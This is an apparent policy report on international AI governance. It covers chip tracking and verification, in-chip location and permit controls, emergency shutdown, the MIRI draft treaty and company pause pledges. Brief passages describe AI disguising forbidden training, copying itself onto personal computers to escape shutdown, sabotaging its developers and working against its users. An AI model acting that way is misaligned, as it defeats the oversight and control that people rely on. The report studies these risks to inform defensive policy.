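Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, because a declared data centre could train a forbidden model while claiming to run an existing one for customers. Training leaves traces in power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that work were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against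 people trying to disguise their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user, or an AI model itself, could make forbidden work look like permitted work.

A stricter check is to have the developer save copies of the model during training and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust. If the results don't match, the developer has lied about the training. Ansari thinks this method still needs research. A trusted computer is hard to find because the United States and China might each suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a group of chips from the outside, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

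Inspections would catch false declarations and tampering. They need no new technology, and nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors provide a model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for sites inspectors can enter, but inspections don't help with sites that are kept secret.

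Hiring the inspectors would also be hard. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspections also take more judgement. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

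### Restricting AI and shutting it down

Limits on training would prevent more capable models from being built. A regulator can write a compute limit now, and the treaty that MIRI researchers drafted later in 2025 proposes specific numbers. Capability limits are less ready because they depend on tests. If a dangerous model already exists, the authorities also have to restrict who runs it and who can train it further, which takes far less computing power than creating it did. They would have to protect the model from theft too, which Barnett and colleagues think needs significant work.

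Better algorithms make every limit less effective, so the authorities might have to restrict research as well. They could track leading researchers to check that none had joined a secret project. Tracking them would need no new technology, but it would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

Emergency shutdown is for cases such as an AI system acting on its own or a large cyberattack. Cutting the power is technically simple if the system runs only in known data centres, but Barnett and colleagues are much less sure that a shutdown would work once the system has copied itself onto thousands of personal computers. Identity checks by cloud companies and banks could make it harder for the system to spread or get money. They also suggest research into two last resorts, shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but they don't know whether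 either would work.

### Aguirre's locks on the chips

Inspectors can't watch every chip all the time, so several plans would build controls into the chips themselves. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute explains how in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Phones already have similar controls that let owners lock them remotely if they're stolen. Each AI chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign messages to a "governor", a remote authority that could be the chip's seller, a government or several governments together.

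The simplest control is a location check, in which the governor sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Suppose a company buys chips for use in Singapore and smuggles them to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. No signal travels faster than light, so a station in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply, instead of the few milliseconds expected from a chip in Singapore. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen stations would be enough, for less than $1 million in total over several years.

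A second control gives each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. This caps the size of a cluster, which limits training because large models require very fast connections between thousands of chips. The cap is becoming less effective as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He considers connection limits inside the chip speculative.

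The third control is a permit from the governor that allows a chip or cluster a certain number of operations, after which it needs a new permit. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would use up a permit for 10^23 operations in about 28 hours. A cluster a hundred times larger would use it up in 17 minutes. To halt AI development, the governor would only have to stop issuing permits. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance once its permit expired.

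Several governments could share the power to issue permits. For example, three out of five might have to sign. If all five had to agree, any one of them could shut down the others' AI, but if three were enough, China would have to worry about three American allies. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone this power over their computers.

Aguirre would start by capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP/s. In an example from Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the US government first asks companies to stop any training above the cap, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. Within about a year, clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) need regular permission from a governor. The US then agrees with China and other chipmaking countries to create an international agency that can lower the cap as algorithms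 improve, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

Aguirre acknowledges that the cap may not work for long. He cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, the cap would have to fall tenfold every two and a half years. Faster chips would also bring smaller clusters under the rules over time, and he expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

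### How soon it could be ready

Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version, while Barnett and colleagues give controls inside chips their lowest grade. These views are compatible because a software update may be enough for a company that wants to obey the law, but a government with its own laboratories could take a chip apart. Ansari therefore asks only for chips that show when someone has tried to break into them, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do.

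Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls for measuring and limiting computation, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies had started in April 2026, when he published his paper, the controls would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. ControlAI expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2029. A switch that has to work before the 2030s would therefore rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power meters and the ability to cut the electricity.

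An international off switch can work, but it is crude. If inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden work, the safe course is to turn everything off, including AI for medical research and ordinary chatbots. Better verification would let more of these uses continue, which would make a halt easier for governments to accept.

Some of the research has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist cites seismic monitoring as a precedent, since it made a treaty banning nuclear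 tests possible. AI is a harder case because a small data centre doesn't produce tremors that can be detected far away, as an underground explosion does.

Cheaper monitoring could also make a pause last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. As their computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to catch up, so the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The agreement is worth keeping until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the months are not a forecast. But the model suggests that a pause should also limit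 new chips, because the growing stock shortens the time to respond.

### What the switch depends on

An off switch works only if dangerous AI continues to need large numbers of specialised chips and those chips remain scarce and traceable. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the chip supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, but Ansari thinks governments have less and less time to take advantage of this. Tracking should therefore start early, because a chip is much harder to find later if nobody recorded its sale.

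Inspectors also need physical access, including to military sites, where governments will be least willing to let them in. The same is true of later plans that rely on monitored data centres, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

Finally, the leading countries have to want the off switch. Aguirre says that the United States and China must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and that verification can then assure each that the other is keeping to its decision. According to War on the Rocks, a country that expects a lasting, decisive advantage from being first has no incentive to join monitoring, because an early warning would help its rival catch up. An off switch is therefore easiest to negotiate while neither side is confident of winning.

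## A draft treaty against superintelligence (November 2025)

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed by the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the broadcaster Steve Bannon as a signatory. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatures.

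Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement leaves companies free to improve their current models. It gives two exit conditions, but no enforcer and no way to recognise a project that is heading for superintelligence. In an American poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development, as Hardin reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The other 95% may include people who would accept a race under some regulation, so the poll doesn't justify the conclusion by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

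The MIRI draft agreement followed in November. Scher and colleagues later presented it as an example of what the October prohibition could look like in practice. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary.

### A council of two

The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries would join later. The two would form an Executive Council, which could add members but would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update the technical limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

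The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limits on training but a 15-member council, on which a majority could order a surprise inspection. The version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for such an inspection, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, each would run its own verification, using satellites and spies, and would receive everything the technical body learned. Two rival powers are more likely to accept this arrangement than one in which smaller countries can outvote them, but each would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence to catch the other.

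Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the agreement would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a system for that ability before building it, so the draft limits training compute and treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

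| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data and uses only methods on an approved list; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
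| Running existing models | Allowed, under monitoring at large sites |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which ControlAI would require a licence. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect.

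People could keep using the chatbots they already have. Anyone can download many of the existing models, so a ban on running them would be unenforceable. A ban on heavily retraining them is more realistic because retraining takes many more chips.

### Sixteen chips

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and almost no private individual owns that many. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter May 2026 account of the agreement, compares sixteen chips to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

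Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses half that capacity, 16 chips perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long.

| Training compute | What the limit covers | Time on 16 chips, 16-bit numbers | Time on 16 chips, 8-bit numbers |
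|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 14.5 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on retraining older models | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all new training | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues give the shorter times because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which an H100 processes about twice as fast. The agreement counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who used 8-bit numbers would reach each limit sooner.

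The chip limit protects the highest threshold well, since few developers would spend two to four years on a single illegal run, but it does little for the lowest. A lab with 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP within two weeks, and inspectors would probably learn of it only if somebody told them. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far been harmless. The middle threshold is more worrying, because the same lab could retrain a powerful model that its developer had released and pass the limit within five months.

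Ten such labs working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. That would be illegal, because the agreement treats chips that share a task as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to notice the link between the labs. ControlAI's limit on data centre size has no rule that counts chips at different sites together.

Countries would first have to find the chips. The treaty text gives them 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites. An appendix sets a slower schedule, in which countries register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. This schedule is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000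 and 1 million H100s into China.

### Why research would have to stop too

A limit on compute works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), so a system as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then fit under the 10^24 limit.

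A newer estimate gives a shorter time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, within each of three Llama generations. Frontier models had improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the rest to better algorithms. They calculated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the system would fit under the limit in 2.6 years.

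The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama generations ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues distrust the results for the generation that gave the highest estimate. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold. They also assumed that small and large training runs benefit equally, because they had too little data to check.

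The next table shows the effect of these rates if research continued freely. At present, 16 chips running at half capacity would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until today's 10^26 FLOP system fits under 10^24 | Time 16 chips would need to train its equal five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 19 days |
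| Ninefold | 2.1 years | 2.5 days |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades. For the 10^24 limit to block systems as capable as today's 10^26 ones for 20 years, the compute needed to build them could fall by a factor of no more than 1.26 a year. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would apply to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

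Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, perhaps with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would not matter.

The agreement would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide whether to ban each kind of work or allow it under supervision. Each country would set penalties for its own researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 researchers, of whom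 perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

### Do the 2025 limits still fit?

Scher and colleagues based their limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since August 2025, a 10^24 FLOP training run in December 2026 would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, about the scale of DeepSeek-R1. If it has fallen sixfold a year, the same run would match one of about 10^25 FLOP then. MIRI estimates that around 30 models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The limit would still keep new models well behind the frontier, but much of its safety margin may be gone.

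Radar Digital reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the margin is even narrower than in the examples above, which start from 10^26. If a frontier model took half that number, an equally capable model would fit under the limit in 3.6 years at the threefold rate, or 2.2 years at the sixfold rate.

At the sixfold rate, restoring the original margin would require lowering the training ban's threshold to about 10^23 FLOP. To keep the four-year gap between the chip limit and the ban, the chip limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to one or two. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the rule would begin to affect people who owned a few good computers.

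Training compute may also now account for less of a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their computing happens after training, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. Scher and colleagues had noted this trend as a possible weakness of their plan.

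The rule on existing models is now the most outdated part of the draft. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running these models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic reported that, a year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, estimates that AI tools had made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the testing organisation METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills AI needs for such research were also getting harder to measure.

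Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training. The 2026 figures suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it. An agreement signed now could keep the training limits if the technical body lowered them often, but inspectors would also have to check what existing models were being used for. That is harder, because the same model on the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to search for a better training algorithm.

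### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join. If a country broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a banned project could attack it with cyberweapons, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and members would agree in advance not to retaliate if it was justified.

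Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but if China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would have to attack a nuclear power and trust it not to retaliate. The threat of attack is therefore least credible against the two countries best able to build superintelligence.

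Members would also have little time to respond. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at 50% utilization. Critics who want a stricter plan would have the chips and the factories destroyed, so that a country breaking the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because people benefit from the AI that runs on them, and they trust inspections and the threat of force to prevent a breakout.

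A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A government that left because it wanted superintelligence would be unlikely to do so voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that worried members could go further, for example by having the United States and China install kill switches in each other's data centres.

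### From a joint declaration to a halt

Scher and colleagues expect that countries would reach the full agreement in stages. In their example, the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. In the second stage, they exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the inspections. Training stops only in the fourth stage, when the agreement takes effect.

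The stages have no dates. The 1991 START nuclear treaty, one of the models for the agreement, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year over that period, it would end up nearly 20,000 times lower, and negotiators could not use the 2025 limits.

In the last two stages, researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely and the world then builds it. The conditions for lifting the halt might include:

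- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) with years of proven success;
- broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a single development project under global monitoring.

World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The list doesn't include public consent, one of the two requirements in the October statement. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but the agreement has no end date and amendments need consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place after the other thought it was safe to end it.

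### Surveillance and lost benefits

The agreement would give governments new powers to monitor data centres and researchers and to punish researchers for forbidden work. An authoritarian government could use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, making their use more transparent and having several countries share control of them.

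These safeguards are sensible, but the main reply depends on a contested forecast. Readers who expect superintelligence soon, and expect it to concentrate power, may accept the surveillance as the smaller danger. Those who expect slow progress and many competing companies would see new police powers introduced against a threat that may never develop.

A halt would also delay medical and scientific advances. Scher and colleagues answer that people would keep today's AI and that developers could still build systems for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials. Developers could build a model that only predicts protein shapes, for example, but not a new general-purpose model that happened to be good at finding drugs because it reasons well broadly. They accept that the halt would mean giving up real benefits, but consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

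How convincing this is depends heavily on the 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year but had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. A halt that removed the danger would save 800 million lives on average, as many as superintelligence would save in 80 years. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, the halt would save 8 million, less than one year's benefit. (Counting future generations would favour the halt in both cases.)

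Experts disagree about the chance by at least that much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

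### Banning research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend these restrictions mainly by arguing that if better algorithms can replace compute, limiting compute alone only delays the dangerous system. That argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, but the likelihood matters when deciding whether the delay is worth restricting research.

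The legal precedents for banning the publication of AI algorithms are weak. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge.

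Deciding which research to ban is also hard. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable, as part of a plan to slow companies down. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and that it is better to restrict some harmless work than to miss work that speeds up progress. They could leave out activities that use very little computing power, but a treaty couldn't, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm with almost none. A ban broad enough to catch such ideas would probably cover some safety research as well.

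### A shorter pause, or help from AI

Some supporters of a pause would make it much shorter. Scher and colleagues agree that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because leaders could end it early if the problem turned out to be easy. But both council members would have to agree to end it, so a country that changed its mind might have to withdraw and give up its chips. The AI Futures Project's later Plan A proposes a verified slowdown instead.

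The most serious argument for a short pause is that AI could do the alignment research itself. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this approach and later disbanded the team, and Anthropic has made the approach a focus of its safety work. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would succeed in time. The first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Such systems might also work against their users, leaving people to extract useful research from an AI they couldn't trust.

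That reply rests on the view that alignment is very difficult, which many researchers dispute. Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows that AI can do much more of the work than it could in 2025. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, where a wrong answer can look right until the system is powerful enough to cause harm. The draft would let researchers use existing models for safety work during the halt. A halt starting in 2026 would leave them with better AI assistants than one starting in 2025, but those assistants would also be better at the research the treaty would ban.

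### What the agreement requires

Like the off switch, the agreement would work only while dangerous AI needs many specialised chips that inspectors can track. China's growing chip industry makes tracking less certain. The halt would have to begin before AI can automate most AI research.

The United States and China would both have to fear superintelligence enough to stop developing it and to threaten force against countries that continued. Scher and colleagues write that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. They admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and repeat this in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

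In its summary, MIRI answers that governments often seem to lack the will for a policy until a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger suddenly changes their minds. Having a text ready would then save time. This is a good reason to draft a treaty, but it gives little indication of whether governments will sign one, because for many other proposals the crisis never came or led to a different response.

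## Promises to pause if rivals pause (2018 to mid-2026)

The MIRI treaty can't happen until the US and Chinese governments both want it. A company can make a conditional pledge at any time, and it gives up little until the rivals it names stop too. But "we will pause if the others do" is too vague to hold anyone to.

A company that promised to pause if its rivals did could keep training because one start-up abroad had not agreed. A usable pledge therefore names the rivals that count, or gives a rule for identifying them, such as any developer less than six months behind the frontier. It also specifies which activities stop, since a company might stop releasing models but keep training them for its own use, or stop large training runs but keep looking for better algorithms.

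The pledge must then say whose confirmation the company will accept that its rivals have stopped. Finally, it must say when the promise lapses, which might be on a set date, when a safety condition is met, or when there is proof that a rival has resumed. Without such a rule, a company could drop its pledge as soon as it heard a rumour that a rival was cheating.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

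OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

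OpenAI was offering to join the other project, which would continue with its help rather than pause. This could still have allowed more time for safety, since a leader with one fewer competitor has less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and ahead, and it would never have to keep the promise as long as it expected to finish first.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tied its own incentives to a good outcome. The clause does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the offer stands.

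In one respect the new principles are closer to a coordinated pause than the charter was. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". However, this is a forecast, and it leaves out what would start such a period and who would take part.

### Halts that ignore rivals

Most companies' written promises to stop depend on their own models rather than on what rivals do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety policies, of which nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

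The wording varies widely. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Meta says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it can't reduce the risk. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decisions on deployment and may accept any remaining risk. NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Amazon and xAI have conditions for withholding a model from users but none for stopping its development.

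METR also counts Google DeepMind among the eight, although the passage it quotes describes when a risk is acceptable and does not contain the word "halt". A model's risk can be acceptable if its security is as good as that of other models with similar capabilities. If those include rivals' models, rivals' weak security could lower DeepMind's own standard.

If companies kept these promises, each would be pausing unilaterally. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to avoid promising that.

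### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones.

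Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
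|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend its existing safeguards to more uses and suggest policies to governments | Make the same argument for well-funded expert groups, probably with much stronger security |
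| AI could sabotage the company or government that relies on it | Publish reports on the risk and on its monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of catastrophe |
| AI automates or greatly speeds up research | Log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

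Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage anyway, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between the standard and Anthropic's own commitments is widest for automated research, where it says it cannot promise any particular level of safety by itself.

What remains of the pause is in an appendix. Two of the commitments there could delay Anthropic's work. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument,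 it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the policy was rewritten to address. The second is also easy to escape because it applies only if all competitors with highly capable models are careful. If, to use invented numbers, there were five such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

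The appendix also does not promise that Anthropic will stop because others have stopped. If every rival halted before building a highly capable model, Anthropic would be clearly in the lead and would have to delay until it could argue that its model was safe. It could then continue while its rivals remained paused.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and described the change as mostly a clarification. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says a model would not count as highly capable if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research for some time before either commitment took effect.

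Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the old policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. That policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would bring heavy burdens or a halt. Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably because they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

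They also see a loss, because a leading company that paused would have made a sacrifice that showed it took the danger seriously, and this might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

### Hunger strikes, marches and the leaders' answers

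Campaigners had already begun asking company leaders for a simpler promise. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reported that Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he "would not release any more frontier models" if the other frontier companies also stopped releasing them. Trazzi thought that if enough leaders said this publicly, a coordinated pause would follow. The San Francisco Standard described his request as a halt to development, which is a much larger demand because a company can develop a model without releasing it. Neither company immediately responded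 to Business Insider.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to an account by the journalist Robert Wright that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He added that he had always hoped companies would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that he also said a pause would need international collaboration.

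This is the closest Hassabis came to what Trazzi wanted, but he was only saying what he would advocate if everyone else had already agreed. He did not commit DeepMind to stopping or say how anyone would confirm that the others had stopped.

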